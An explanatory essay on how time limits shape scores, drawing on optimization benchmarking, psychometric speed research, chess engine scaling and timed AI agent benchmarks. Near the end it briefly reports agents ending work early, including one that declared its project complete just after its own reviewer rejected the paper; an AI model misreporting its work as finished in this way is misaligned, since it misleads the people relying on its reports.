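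How long someone has to answer is different from how long the question stays visible. The chimpanzee Ayumu can note the positions of the numbers 1 to 9 after seeing them for 60 milliseconds. Many people struggle to locate even one number in that time, and giving them an extra hour to answer wouldn't help.

### Turning a curve back into one number

Since the curves of A and B cross, testing at several deadlines doesn't produce a single winner. Such crossings are common. *Benchmarking in Optimization* (2020), a guide to comparing programs that search for good solutions, reports that the best kind of program tends to depend on the budget. Programs that use a quick approximation of the problem are often preferable on a small budget, while evolution strategies, which repeatedly vary and select solutions, become more competitive as the budget grows. Researchers have also measured crossings between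 people and AI agents.

Instead of setting a deadline, an examiner can fix the quality and compare how long each system takes to reach it. *Benchmarking in Optimization* points out that such results are easier to interpret, because "ten times faster" is more tangible than "0.2% better". If the target is 60, A reaches it in a hundredth of a second and B in 1,000 seconds, so A is 100,000 times as fast. But A never reaches 75, so the choice of target can decide the winner, just as the choice of deadline can.

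Another option is to score the whole run. *KAYROS* (2026), which presents a program for planning delivery routes, describes a measure called the primal integral. It adds up the gap between the program's best solution so far and a reference solution throughout the run. A program therefore does badly if it takes a long time to find anything useful or if its final solution is poor. In a table of final results, two programs that found the same solution would score the same, even if one found it in the first few seconds and the other just before the limit.

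A similar measure for A and B is the average score over the run. In a run of 1,000 seconds, A averages 60 and B about 53.5, although they finish with the same score. B's average is higher than A's if the run lasts more than about 45 minutes. The examiner still has to choose the length of the run, and may also have to decide how much each part counts. *KAYROS* mentions a version of the integral that weights the parts differently.

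A ranking can avoid such choices only if one curve stays above the other at every deadline that matters.

### Taking the computer out of the comparison

If the examiner can copy the programs, running both on the same computer makes *s* equal. After 100 seconds on A's computer, B's program leads by 95 to 60. On B's computer, A's program leads by 50 to 45. The winner changes because B's program overtakes A's after 10,000 steps, and B's computer completes only 1,000 steps in 100 seconds. A shared computer can also be unfair to one of the programs, since a program written for thousands of processors working at once may run very badly on a single processor.

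Giving both programs the same number of steps removes the computer from the comparison. But the examiner must then choose a number of steps instead of a deadline, and that choice still affects which program leads. A's program leads 50 to 45 after 1,000 steps, while B's leads 75 to 60 after 100,000.

A programmer may be able to get most of the benefit of both programs by writing a third that gives half its steps to A's program and half to B's, then prints the better answer. It would score about 47 after 1,000 steps and 70 after 100,000, and would never trail the better of the two by more than about 4.5 points. This works only if the third program can determine which answer is better. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian construct programs with a related guarantee that holds under any time constraints, provided a constant factor of speed doesn't matter.

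Researchers have tried several substitutes for counting steps. *Benchmarking in Optimization* describes dividing a program's running time by the time a standard program needs for a comparable problem. This corrects for the computer's speed, but the examiner must run the standard program on the same computer, which is impossible with a brain or a sealed machine. Researchers also count how many candidate solutions a program evaluates. That count doesn't depend on the computer, but it can mislead if one program does much more work per candidate than another. *Benchmarking in Optimization* recommends reporting both the count and the running time.

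The examiner can't see inside the systems but can still count their actions, as in the untimed version of Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's test. But two systems that take the same number of actions may run different numbers of computational steps, because each can compute for any length of time between actions.

### Removing the deadline, or asking harder questions

Without a deadline, only the caps matter, so B beats A by 95 to 60 on any computer. But it is hard to know when to stop the test. B gains only 0.6 points in the nearly three hours between 100,000 and 110,000 seconds, so an examiner could easily mistake its score for its cap. Removing the deadline also brings back the problem of exhaustive search. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo add that a very long test may train the system and so raise the ability it is supposed to measure.

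Harder questions can also reveal a cap. Suppose a score of 60 means that a system can solve problems up to a difficulty of 60. A's program then can't solve a problem with a difficulty of 70 on any computer, while B solves it in about 77 minutes. Both fail if the limit is 100 seconds, so the harder problem reveals the cap only if the examiner also allows more time.

Some problems are hard only because they take many steps. Multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers takes far longer than multiplying two 3-digit numbers, but the same method works for both. A test full of such problems would mostly measure speed. In Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's environments, a difficult problem also requires more observations. They note that a very intelligent agent might score no better than a random one because it hasn't seen enough to find the pattern.

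### Why no finite test is long enough

Suppose the examiner tests B for 10,000 seconds and gets a final score of 75. Someone then copies B and adds one instruction that stops the copy from improving after 100,000 steps. The copy gets the same score as B at every deadline up to 10,000 seconds. After that, B improves to 95, while the copy stays at 75 forever.

A longer test would distinguish these two systems. But however long the test is, someone could make a copy that stops improving just after it ends. So a finite test can't show what a system would do with more time, unless the system already has a perfect score.

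Dowe and Hernández-Orallo reach a similar conclusion about a test meant for every kind of system. They define a system's result as the best score it gets under any setting of time and resolution (how finely the test presents its information), as the length of the test goes to infinity. Any real test tries only some settings for a limited time, so it tends to underestimate the system. They call this way of measuring intelligence at most "semi-computable", which roughly means that an examiner can raise the estimate after finding a better result but can never confirm that no better result remains.

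An examiner who can open the system can measure *s* directly, count steps, and move the program to another computer. Reading the program of B's copy would also reveal the extra instruction. But no general method can determine from a program's text whether it will ever produce a better answer, because this would require predicting whether any given program halts. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo point out that limits on a system's resources could make the question answerable in theory. In practice, even one kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states, far too many to check.

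It is also not always obvious where the program ends and the computer begins. Russell and Subramanian divide a physical agent into a program and an architecture, which runs the program and connects it to the environment. Many programs run on an interpreter, another program that translates their instructions as the program runs. An examiner could count the interpreter as part of the program or the architecture. If a programmer replaces it with one that is ten times as fast, the improvement counts toward *Q* in the first case and *s* in the second.

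### Judging the box as delivered

A buyer who needs an answer in 100 seconds will get a better one from A, and has no reason to care whether the program or the computer makes it better. A rival who has to beat A in a timed contest has no reason to care either.

The objection is right for these purposes, and a fixed-time score is the one to use. *Benchmarking in Optimization* considers clock time more meaningful when a program has to finish by the next morning or make stock-market predictions within seconds. Russell and Subramanian also see little practical value in a program that would find the right move far too late, like the exhaustive chess player. A program meets their own standard, *bounded optimality*, if it does as well as any program could on the same machine and in the same environment.

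A buyer who has no fixed deadline but loses something by waiting can calculate when to stop. *Observation Subset Selection as Local Compilation of Performance Profiles* combines the performance curve with a function that gives the value of a result based on its quality and when it arrives. Suppose the value is the score minus one point for every 100 seconds of waiting. The buyer should then stop B after about 11 minutes, when its score of 57 is worth 51 points, so A's immediate 60 is better. If the value drops by only one point per 1,000 seconds, the buyer should let B run for almost two hours. Its score of 72 is then worth about 66 points, which is better than A's 60.

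But each box's score measures its program and computer together, so A's 60 and B's 45 don't show that A has the better program, or even that each program suits its computer. With a deadline of 100 seconds, swapping the programs would raise the score of A's fast computer from 60 to 95 and that of B's slow one from 45 to 50. A is the better purchase, but neither box is bounded-optimal by Russell and Subramanian's standard.

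The difference between judging a program and judging a delivered system also matters to a rival, because programs are easy to copy. A rival who beats B in a 100-second contest today could lose tomorrow to the same program running on a faster computer.

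## What timed tests of people show

Psychologists have spent about a century trying to separate how well people think from how fast they think. They have had only answers and times to work with, because nobody can move a person's way of thinking to a faster brain the way an examiner can move a program to another computer.

Discussions of timed testing usually begin with two ideal kinds of test. A *speed test* has easy items and a short limit, and the score is the number of items finished. A *power test*, also called a potential test, has hard items and ample time, and the score is the number right. Van der Linden (2009) points out in *Conceptual Issues in Response-Time Modeling* that neither kind exists in a pure form, and he considers every real test a mixture of the two. Even able people sometimes get easy items wrong, and an examiner then has to decide whether a quick mistake counts as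 fast work.

Raven's matrices, a reasoning test in which people choose the figure that completes a pattern, began as a power test, with no time limit. *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?* (Gonthier, 2023) quotes a comparison with the high jump in defence of this design. If jumpers had to start at the lowest bar and had only a few minutes, the best couldn't show how high they can jump. Psychologists often set a time limit anyway, because some people will work on the problems for over an hour.

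In *Ability, motivation, and speed* (1937), Thurstone defined a person's ability as the difficulty at which they have an even chance of completing a task given unlimited time. By this definition, a student who needs hours to reach difficulty 60 is more able than a classmate who reaches 50 within seconds and then stops improving. Thurstone thought that motivation affects how fast someone works but not the level they can reach, so boredom would delay the first student but not stop her from reaching 60.

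No finite test can reach this limit, so any estimate of it depends on what the examiner assumes about longer times. Van der Linden describes a model by Roskam in which a person's effective ability is mental speed multiplied by time, the same product as in *Q*(*s* × *t*). Doubling the time doubles the odds of success. Someone with a 10 per cent chance after one minute would have a 50 per cent chance after nine minutes and 90 per cent after 81, so anyone could solve any problem given enough time. In a later model by Wang and Hanson, the chance of success levels off, as it does in Thurstone's definition.

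### Estimating ability and pace separately

Most people can work faster if they accept more mistakes. Suppose Anna gets 90 per cent of items right at 40 seconds each and 80 per cent at 20 seconds, while Ben gets 70 per cent right at 60 seconds and 55 per cent at 30. Both lose accuracy when they hurry, but Anna is faster and more accurate than Ben whether both hurry or both take their time. An examiner who only compared people with each other could wrongly conclude that hurrying improves accuracy. To measure the trade-off, the examiner must get each person to work at different speeds.

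Van der Linden (2005), in *A Hierarchical Framework for Modeling Speed and Accuracy on Test Items*, models answers and response times with two separate equations. In the form he gives in 2009, they are

$$p = c + (1-c)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}, \qquad \ln T = \beta - \tau + \varepsilon$$

- *p* is the probability that a person answers an item correctly, and *T* is the time they take.
- θ (theta) is the person's ability and *b* is the item's difficulty.
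- *a* is how sharply the item separates abler people from less able ones, and *c* is the chance of guessing the answer.
- β (beta) is the amount of work the item requires and τ is the person's pace, both on a logarithmic scale.
- ε (epsilon) is random variation.

In the left equation, the chance of success rises as a person's ability increases relative to the item's difficulty. If *c* is 0.2 and *a* is 1, someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a 60 per cent chance, and someone whose ability is one unit higher has a 78 per cent chance. The right equation amounts to dividing work by pace. If a person typically needs 60 seconds for an item, someone who works at twice the pace typically needs 30.

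*b* and β need to be kept separate because long problems aren't always difficult. Van der Linden compares adding two three-digit numbers with a longer sum that also includes two two-digit numbers. If one person does the short sum in 9 seconds and another does the long one in 13, the second person may well work faster. But anyone who can do the short sum can probably do the long one, so the two sums hardly differ in difficulty.

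The model is hierarchical because a second level describes how ability and pace vary together across people, and how difficulty and work vary together across items. Van der Linden reports these correlations from several studies:

| Test | Ability and pace | Difficulty and work |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, US armed forces | 0.04 | 0.65 |
| US accountancy exam | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Dutch as a foreign language | 0.25 | 0.51 |
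| GMAT, quantitative section | −0.25 | −0.33 |
| Natural World Assessment Test | −0.65 | – |

More able people worked faster on some tests and slower on others. Van der Linden suggests that they manage their time better, speeding up when the limit is tight and slowing down when they have time to spare. If so, the correlation between ability and speed depends partly on the time limit and doesn't show whether able people have faster brains.

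A quick brain, a short method or a willingness to guess can each raise the pace τ, so τ doesn't measure computational steps per second. The ability θ is the ability a person shows at the pace they chose, so it differs from Thurstone's ability. If Anna hurries and Ben doesn't, Anna's estimated ability will be too low for a fair comparison. The model therefore estimates one point on each person's trade-off between pace and accuracy, but not the whole curve.

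The model also assumes that people keep a constant pace throughout the test. In the accountancy exam, people were slower at the start, but by no more than 1.3 seconds on items that took about a minute on average. *Modeling the Intraindividual Relation of Ability and Speed within a Test* (Mutak, 2024) describes an extension by Fox and Marianti that lets pace change during the test.

### Reaction times and test scores

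Psychologists can also measure mental speed with tasks so simple that almost everyone gets them right, such as pressing a key when a light comes on. People who score higher on intelligence tests tend to react faster. Rabbitt (1996), in *Intelligence is not just mental speed*, describes the early correlations as very modest, accounting for 3 to 9 per cent of the variance, or differences between people. That corresponds to correlations of about 0.17 to 0.30.

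Sheppard and Vernon (2008), in *Intelligence and speed of information-processing*, combined 172 studies with 53,542 participants. *The relationship between intelligence and reaction time varies with age* reports that their review found correlations with general intelligence of −0.22 for simple reaction time and −0.40 for reaction time when people choose among eight responses. The correlations are negative because people with higher scores tend to take less time. They correspond to 5 and 16 per cent of the variance.

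Many studies test students, who vary less in ability than the general population, which can make correlations look too weak. Deary, Der and Ford (2001) tested 900 people aged 56 who were broadly representative of the Scottish population. Intelligence scores had a correlation of −0.31 with simple reaction time and −0.49 with reaction time when choosing among four responses, accounting for 10 and 24 per cent of the variance.

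Time limits could explain part of the link between test scores and reaction speed. As Rabbitt notes, it is unsurprising that people who do well on timed tests are also quick at simple decisions. In *How Speededness of a Reasoning Test and the Complexity of Mental Speed*, Borter, Schlegel and Troche (2023) examined this by giving 200 people a timed reasoning test and then asking them to press a key to show which of one, two or four rectangles contained a plus sign. The correlation between reasoning and reaction time was −0.42, and it weakened slightly after a statistical correction for the effect of the time limit.

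After the correction, people's basic reaction speed was related only to how much the time limit affected them, not to their reasoning. Their reasoning still correlated with how much longer they took when there were more rectangles to choose from. Fast reactions may therefore help people finish a timed test without helping them reason.

The correction is statistical, and everyone in this study took the reasoning test with a time limit. Earlier experiments that compared timed and untimed tests had mixed results. In one that Borter and colleagues summarise, mental speed correlated slightly more with the untimed tests, though the difference was not significant. In another, with 367 participants, it correlated more with the timed ones. Both found a link between mental speed and scores on untimed tests, so time limits can't fully explain the link.

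### Relaxing the limit

Gonthier reports from earlier research that timed and untimed versions of Raven's matrices correlate very well and that time pressure has little effect on people's rank order. This suggests that time limits don't mostly reward fast people, because if they did, relaxing them should change the rankings a lot.

Time limits affect people's scores. Gonthier randomly assigned 295 students to do 18 of Raven's problems with no limit, a 20-minute limit or a 10-minute limit. Compared with the group with no limit, the 20-minute group scored 0.35 standard deviations lower and the 10-minute group scored 0.59 lower. On a scale with a standard deviation of 15, like IQ, those differences would be about 5 and 9 points. A score from a test with one time limit therefore shouldn't be compared with norms from a test with another.

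Few of these students ran out of time. Nearly everyone in the untimed group finished within 20 minutes, and the average student with a 20-minute limit used only about half of it. Even the 10-minute group reached about 98 per cent of the problems. Students with a limit did worse partly because they hurried more than necessary, starting with the first problem. But they were also less accurate than untimed students who spent the same time on a problem. They reported less confidence, and the 10-minute group reported less use of a careful strategy, working out the missing figure before looking at the options.

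In the formula *Q*(*s* × *t*), a deadline affects an answer only by stopping the computation early. But a person who knows about the deadline may think differently from the start, so the formula would fit a program interrupted without warning better than it fits a student who knows the time limit.

### Higher scorers take longer on hard problems

Without a time limit, Gonthier's more able students spent longer on the difficult problems. This difference mostly disappeared under the 10-minute limit. *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing* (Schirner, Deco and Ritter, 2023) found a similar pattern in 1,176 young adults who took an untimed test of 24 pattern problems arranged from easy to hard. The more problems people got right, the longer they typically spent on each right answer (a correlation of 0.72).

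The test's design could explain that correlation. The test stopped after five wrong answers in a row, so high scorers reached harder problems, which take longer. Schirner and colleagues therefore compared response times on each problem separately. High scorers were faster to give right answers on the first eight problems but slower on the remaining 16. They were faster on separate tests of simple processing speed.

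Guessing may account for some of the difference on the hard problems. When low scorers choose the right option on a hard multiple-choice problem, they are more likely to have guessed, and guessing is quick. But guessing doesn't explain why Gonthier's more able students slowed down, because that analysis also included wrong answers.

Schirner and colleagues also built computer models of 650 participants' brains. In the simulations, more synchronised activity made decisions slower but more accurate, because the models accumulated more evidence before each decision. This mechanism is possible but not established. In the participants themselves, the average strength of connections between brain regions was almost unrelated to general intelligence (a correlation of 0.02).

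### The case that speed underlies ability

Some psychologists believe that mental speed is the main source of differences in intelligence. *Mene Mene Tekel Upharsin* describes Arthur Jensen's proposal that people differ in general intelligence partly because they differ in how fast they carry out elementary operations, such as taking in information and retrieving it from memory. Gonthier explains how this could work. People hold the parts of a problem in working memory, where they soon fade, and a fast thinker can combine more of them before that happens.

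The best evidence for this view is Deary and colleagues' correlation of −0.49, which is large for a task that requires almost no reasoning. Reaction times also lengthen with age, as other mental abilities decline. The view is also consistent with the finding that high scorers are slow on hard problems, because response time on a hard problem reflects persistence as well as speed. Someone who thinks for two minutes may complete more steps per second than someone who gives up after 30 seconds.

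But the correlations don't show that speed causes ability. Brain health, for example, might make people both faster and better at reasoning. If speed were the cause, training people to be faster should make them better at other tasks, but Schirner and colleagues note that such training doesn't carry over to tasks people haven't practised. *Scoring Alternatives for Mental Speed Tests* describes rival theories in which reasoning depends mainly on how much a person can hold in working memory. Mashburn (2023) discusses another candidate, the ability to focus attention and avoid distraction. Speed may well contribute to human intelligence, but the evidence doesn't establish that it is the main source.

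### From people to machines

Even if speed underlies human ability, the evidence comes from brains that run at similar speeds, whereas computers can differ in speed by a factor of a million. In Borter and colleagues' experiment, over 99 per cent of reaction times were between 100 and 1,100 milliseconds, an 11-fold range. Among Gonthier's students who worked without a time limit, the slowest took about eight times as long as the fastest.

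Extending the human correlation to much faster machines gives absurd results. Suppose being one standard deviation faster means being 20 per cent faster, and raises the expected score by 0.49 standard deviations, as in Deary and colleagues' sample. A machine that became a million times as fast would gain about 76 standard deviations in speed, so its expected score would rise by about 37 standard deviations, or about 560 IQ points. But a program that picks answers at random would score no better on the faster machine.

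The proposed mechanism may not apply to computers either. If slow thinkers fail because they forget part of the problem before they can use it, their success depends on how fast they think relative to how fast they forget. A computer running a million times slower still keeps its intermediate results, so it can reach the same answer later.

The stable rankings on Raven's matrices also depend on people having similar speeds. A 20-minute limit gives nearly every student enough time to finish, so removing it doesn't help one student far more than another. The same limit would give the one-second machine 1,200 times as long as it needs and the one-week machine about a five-hundredth of the time it needs.

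## What extra time buys in chess and in current AI

Researchers have measured how far extra time makes up for a weaker program, most thoroughly in chess. A chess program can run at any speed, and the Elo scale converts its results into a rating. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64 per cent.

In the late 1970s, the computer scientist Ken Thompson matched his chess machine Belle against copies of itself that looked one ply (one move by one player) further ahead. The three-ply copy scored 4 points out of 20 against the four-ply one, a gap of about 240 Elo points. The four-ply copy scored 5.5 out of 20 against the five-ply one, a gap of about 170. A rule of thumb from that period was that each doubling of speed added 100 Elo points, but Thompson found that the gains shrank above a rating of about 2000.

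Later experiments found the same pattern over a much wider range. This table shows how many points the engine Houdini 3 gained when it could examine twice as many positions per move.

| Positions per move | Elo points gained |
|---|---|
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 303 |
| 16,000 to 32,000 | 208 |
| 128,000 to 256,000 | 136 |
| 1 million to 2 million | 93 |
| 2 million to 4 million | 79 |

When engines search even more positions, extra time hardly matters. In a 100-game match between two copies of the engine Stockfish 8, the copy with 90 seconds on its clock beat the copy with 45 by a margin worth only 14 rating points, though 100 games are too few to measure such a small gap precisely. Draws may explain some of the shrinking benefit. Once neither side makes serious mistakes, a better move seldom changes the result, so an engine's rating can level off while its moves are still improving.

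### A champion's level on a 1994 home computer

In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), a forum writer with the username hippke asked how old a computer could be and still play at Garry Kasparov's level with a modern engine. A *hardware overhang* exists when computers are already powerful enough for a task but nobody has written a good enough program. The experiment had three steps:

1. Stockfish 8 played 10,000 matches against slower versions of itself and against older engines. The number of positions it could examine varied.
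2. Old benchmark results linked each number of positions to a computer speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, assuming a normal tournament time limit.
3. Release dates of processors linked each speed to a year.

Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3400 when it ran at about 100,000 million instructions per second (MIPS). At 68 MIPS, its rating dropped to 2850, the same as Kasparov's. A home computer with a 100-megahertz 486 processor, on sale from 1994, ran at about 70 MIPS. Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, was a supercomputer with 480 special chess chips.

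hippke simulated the slow computer and gave it more memory than a real 486 would have had. Correcting for this and similar advantages costs about a factor of two in speed. Computers were then doubling in speed about every 18 months, so the correction moves the date to about 1996, still before Kasparov's defeat. Another possible error works in the opposite direction. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, a follow-up, notes that matches between versions of the same engine exaggerate differences in strength. Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 are 631 points apart in the Stockfish team's own tests but only 379 apart on a list that includes many engines. If the 2020 experiment exaggerated in the same way, Stockfish 8 would lose less strength on a slow computer than it seemed to, and an even older machine might be enough.

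The experiment kept the thinking time fixed and used a better program to make up for a slower computer. More thinking time could also make up for it. Stockfish 8 examines about 71 million positions per second on a fast home computer from 2021 and about 1,000 on one from 1989. The older machine would need about 20 hours to examine as many positions as the newer one does in a second. Given that time and enough memory, it should play about as well.

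Making up for a worse program is harder. The follow-up found that Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computation as Stockfish 13, from 2021, to play equally well. Eight times as much computation, roughly the improvement in home computers over those years, closed 189 points of the gap. These were all games of 30 seconds or less, so the figures may differ at longer time limits.

Rebel 6, an older engine from the 1990s, was much further behind. It played 1,911 games against Stockfish 13 on the same modern hardware, winning none and drawing 18, which put it about 941 rating points below Stockfish. From this result, the experimenter estimated that about 200 times the computation of a 1994 computer had raised Rebel's rating only from 2415 to 2689, which is about 36 points per doubling of computation.

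Rebel matched Stockfish when it examined about 800 times as many positions per move, but only because Stockfish was examining very few. If Stockfish ran at full speed and Rebel kept gaining 36 points per doubling, Rebel would need about 26 doublings to catch up, or nearly 70 million times as much computation. It would probably need more, since the gain from each doubling shrinks. The time a weaker program needs to match a better one therefore depends on how long the better one runs.

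### Were home computers already superhuman but slow?

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* records that Deep Blue beat Kasparov under standard tournament time limits. Engines on home computers in 1997 had ratings of only about 2400 to 2500. People in an online discussion disagree about whether these engines were already superhuman but slow.

One participant argues that a home computer would have become stronger than Deep Blue if it had run for long enough. Another doubts this. He points out that people also play better with more time, and says they historically gained more from it than engines did. In correspondence chess, where a player may spend days on a move, experts concentrated on the most important lines of play and could follow them much further than an engine. He adds that a home computer might have had only 16 megabytes of memory, so it might not have been able to use all the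 extra time.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. The first participant compares an engine given extra time with a person given the usual time, while the second gives both extra time. An engine could easily win the first comparison and lose the second.

Even with 200 times the computation of a 1994 computer, Rebel had an estimated rating of 2689, about 160 points below Kasparov's. At 36 points per doubling of computation, it would need about 4,500 times the original amount to reach his level. If a move normally takes three minutes, a 1994 computer would have needed more than nine days per move, and about a year for its side of a 40-move game.

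This is a rough estimate, because ratings from games between engines may not match human ratings exactly, and the gains per doubling would probably keep shrinking. The effect of memory is also uncertain. Changing its size affects Stockfish by only a few rating points, but a nine-day search would strain 16 megabytes far more than an ordinary game does. Still, it is plausible that some home engines were human-level but far from human-speed, and more plausible than the same claim about exhaustive search, which would need far longer than the age of the universe. But an engine that matches Kasparov when only the engine has extra time may be weaker than him when both have nine days per move.

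### Experts and AI agents with the same number of hours

METR found a similar reversal in 2024 with RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks given to human experts and AI agents, which are language models that can run programs and use the results to decide what to do next. According to Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2025), a chapter of a yearly report on AI, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours.

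The experts' scores must therefore have grown between two hours and 32 by a factor eight times as large as the agents' scores did. A rate score from the two-hour test would have predicted the 32-hour result very poorly. Unlike the change of leader, the figure "four times as high" depends on where the scale starts, which on RE-Bench is the quality of the starting solution that participants receive.

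More recent tests don't settle whether experts still overtake agents when given more time. *Buildrix* (2026) compares agents with engineers on eight building engineering tasks. The agents averaged 78 and the engineers 84, though the agents matched or beat the engineer on three tasks. However, the comparison uses each engineer's reported working time and the agents' running time, so it doesn't show how either side's score would change with a longer limit.

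*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) did vary the time limit, but had no human participants. Its 26 engineering tasks include designing an aircraft and locating the faults that caused an earthquake, and their full time limits range from 4 to 18 hours. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting solution, and 100 means reaching a target that the team considered about the best achievable. The team tested six models at limits from 1/128 of the full time up to the full time, doubling at each step.

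On an eight-hour task, the shortest limit is just under four minutes. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by 5 to 7 points at limits up to an eighth of the full time (one hour on such a task). They were level at a quarter of the full time, and Claude Fable 5.2 led 54.6 to 44.2 at the full limit. So the performance curves of different AI models still cross. It is unknown whether those of agents and people still do, but the strongest agents no longer stop improving after a few hours, which weakens one possible explanation for the reversal in 2024.

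### Where the gains shrink and where they grow

Each doubling of the time added about 5 points for the two GPT models that Cole and colleagues tested at every limit. For the two Claude models, a doubling added about 2 points at the shortest limits but about 10 at the longest. In chess, by contrast, each doubling adds less than the one before.

Gains per doubling of time can grow while gains per minute shrink. On an eight-hour task, the Claude models would gain about 2 points from the first four extra minutes, or half a point per minute. The last doubling would bring 10 points but take four extra hours, or about 0.04 points per minute.

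Gains levelled off on other tasks. Scores for designing concrete buildings and for page layout rose by about 9 points in the second quarter of a full-length run and by 2 in the last quarter. Giving finished runs another hour raised scores by about half a point, which could be chance. Some agents in the aircraft task kept working after reaching their best design and submitted a worse one.

Splitting the time between two attempts did not help either. In a randomised test on five tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol had either one full-length run or two half-length runs, of which the experimenters kept the one that did better on the examples the agent could see. The single long run scored 5.7 points higher on average, and still scored 3.4 points higher when the better short run was chosen with hindsight. Some agents on RE-Bench, by contrast, had done best with many 30-minute attempts.

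A longer time limit can also greatly improve the score of a model that does badly under a short one. *AutoDataBench* (2026) tests how well agents write material for training other models. When Kimi K3's limit rose from 45 to 180 minutes, its score rose from 0.184 to 0.541.

| Part of the test | 45 minutes | 180 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Terminal-Bench | 0.06 | 0.44 |
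| Terminal-Bench-Science | 0.18 | 0.62 |

Kimi K3 was best at AutomationBench with the short limit and best at Terminal-Bench-Science with the long one. A single time limit can therefore give a misleading picture of both a model's strengths and how it compares with other models.

*Into the Unknown* (2026) seems to contradict these results, because it finds no evidence that longer runs produce better research papers. When two agents worked on the same problem, the one that ran longer did worse more often than it did better. But the experimenters didn't assign different time limits at random, so the agents that ran longest may have been less capable or may have run into more trouble. Running time is therefore a poor sign of quality, but these agents might still have done worse with less time.

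### Limits that change behaviour without running out

An agent may do better with a longer time limit even if it doesn't use the extra time. Cole and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same tasks with a stated limit of either four or eight hours. With eight hours, it scored 14.3 points higher on aircraft design and 7.1 points higher on forecasting storm surges. Yet of the runs given eight hours, 38 of 48 on aircraft design and 40 of 48 on storm surges finished within four. No run reached its limit, so the limit stated in the instructions must have changed how the model worked.

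*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) reports that, with DeepSeek V4 Pro, the quality of the agent's work after the same number of minutes varied with the total time it was allowed. The prompts were almost identical apart from the time limit and reminders of how much time was left.

These results resemble Gonthier's finding that students hurry from the first problem when they know there is a limit. They are also a problem for the formula *Q*(*s* × *t*), in which a program's quality depends only on the number of steps it has completed, because Opus's quality also depends on the announced limit. An examiner therefore can't stop an eight-hour run after four hours and treat the result as Opus's four-hour score. The prediction about faster computers is less certain too. If Opus ran twice as fast but was still told it had four hours, it might not do as well as it does when told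 it has eight.

Models also differ in how much of the time limit they use. On the same engineering tasks, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol worked almost until the end of every limit, while Claude Opus 5.5 used 60 to 75 per cent of the time. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes more extreme cases. One agent tried and rejected six approaches to its problem within 14 hours, then never revised its approach in the 110 hours it had left. Another declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer rejected the paper again.

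Experimenters can sometimes make an agent continue. The same paper notes that the people who ran GPT-5.5 on the PostTrainBench benchmark prompted it to carry on each time it stopped early. Without such prompts, a test with a long time limit measures how long an agent keeps working as well as what it could achieve within the limit. *AgentTime* (2026) separately tests whether agents can estimate and control their own running time.

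### Can a weaker model catch up?

In the same engineering tests, a weaker model scored lower than a stronger one despite having far more time. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 12.4 at the full time limit, while GPT-6.1 Sol scored 14.7 at 1/32 of the limit, or 15 minutes on an eight-hour task. A run cost about $1.40 with either model.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained only about 11 points over the whole 128-fold range, or about 1.6 points per doubling. At that rate, it would need roughly 18 more doublings to reach the 41.2 points that GPT-6.1 Sol got at the full limit. For an eight-hour task, that would mean about 240 years. This shows how little the extra time was helping, but it isn't a forecast, especially since the model used a smaller share of its time as the limit grew.

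Extra time can make up for a small difference between models more easily than a large one. GPT-6 Astra scored 44.2 at the full limit and gained about 5 points from each doubling, so it would have scored about 39 with half the time. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 41.2 at the full limit, so it could match Astra by taking about twice as long. Similarly, among the chess engines, Stockfish 3 could catch its successor with extra time, but Rebel was too far behind to catch up.

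Training can also give a model a better curve, as better programming did for Stockfish. In 2024, OpenAI introduced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Stanford HAI reports that it scored 74.4 per cent on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, while the earlier GPT-4o scored 9.3 per cent. The newer model was also 30 times slower and nearly six times as expensive.

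| | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 9.3 | 74.4 |
| Score per unit of time (GPT-4o's time = 1) | 9.3 | 2.5 |
| Score per unit of cost (GPT-4o's cost = 1) | 9.3 | about 12 |

GPT-4o has the higher score per unit of time, but o1 has the higher score per unit of cost and the higher total score. Someone who wants to solve olympiad problems would still choose o1. GPT-4o might not have matched o1 even if given 30 times as long to answer, because OpenAI designed o1 to use that extra time.

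Better training can make up for size without any extra thinking time. Stanford HAI also compares the smallest models that scored above 60 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. In 2022 the smallest was PaLM, with 540 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). By 2024, Phi-3-mini had reached the same level with 3.8 billion. So when a small model matches a much larger one, an examiner can't tell from the scores alone whether extra thinking time or better training made the difference.

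### What current tests count as time

Which current model wins a comparison can depend on whether the examiner limits time, tokens or money. In the engineering tests, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score at the full time limit. When the models were compared at equal numbers of tokens, GPT-6 Astra did best at every amount it used. At equal spending, GPT-6.1 Sol did best from about $0.33 to about $50 per attempt, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did best below that. All three comparisons use the same scores, so the winner changes only because the limited resource does.

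Other tests differ in whether they count the machine's time, a person's time or something else.

| Test | What it counts | Kind of score | Can a fast, weak system profit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | Time a skilled person needs for the task | Untimed for the AI | Not from speed alone |
| t-AGI | Time the human experts have | Depends on how much time the AI has | Yes, if the AI's limit is short |
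| International Mathematical Olympiad | Clock time | Fixed-time | Only as far as its ability allows |
| TML-Bench | Clock time | Fixed-time, at three deadlines | Mostly at the shortest deadline |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Actions | Untimed, with a charge for actions | No |

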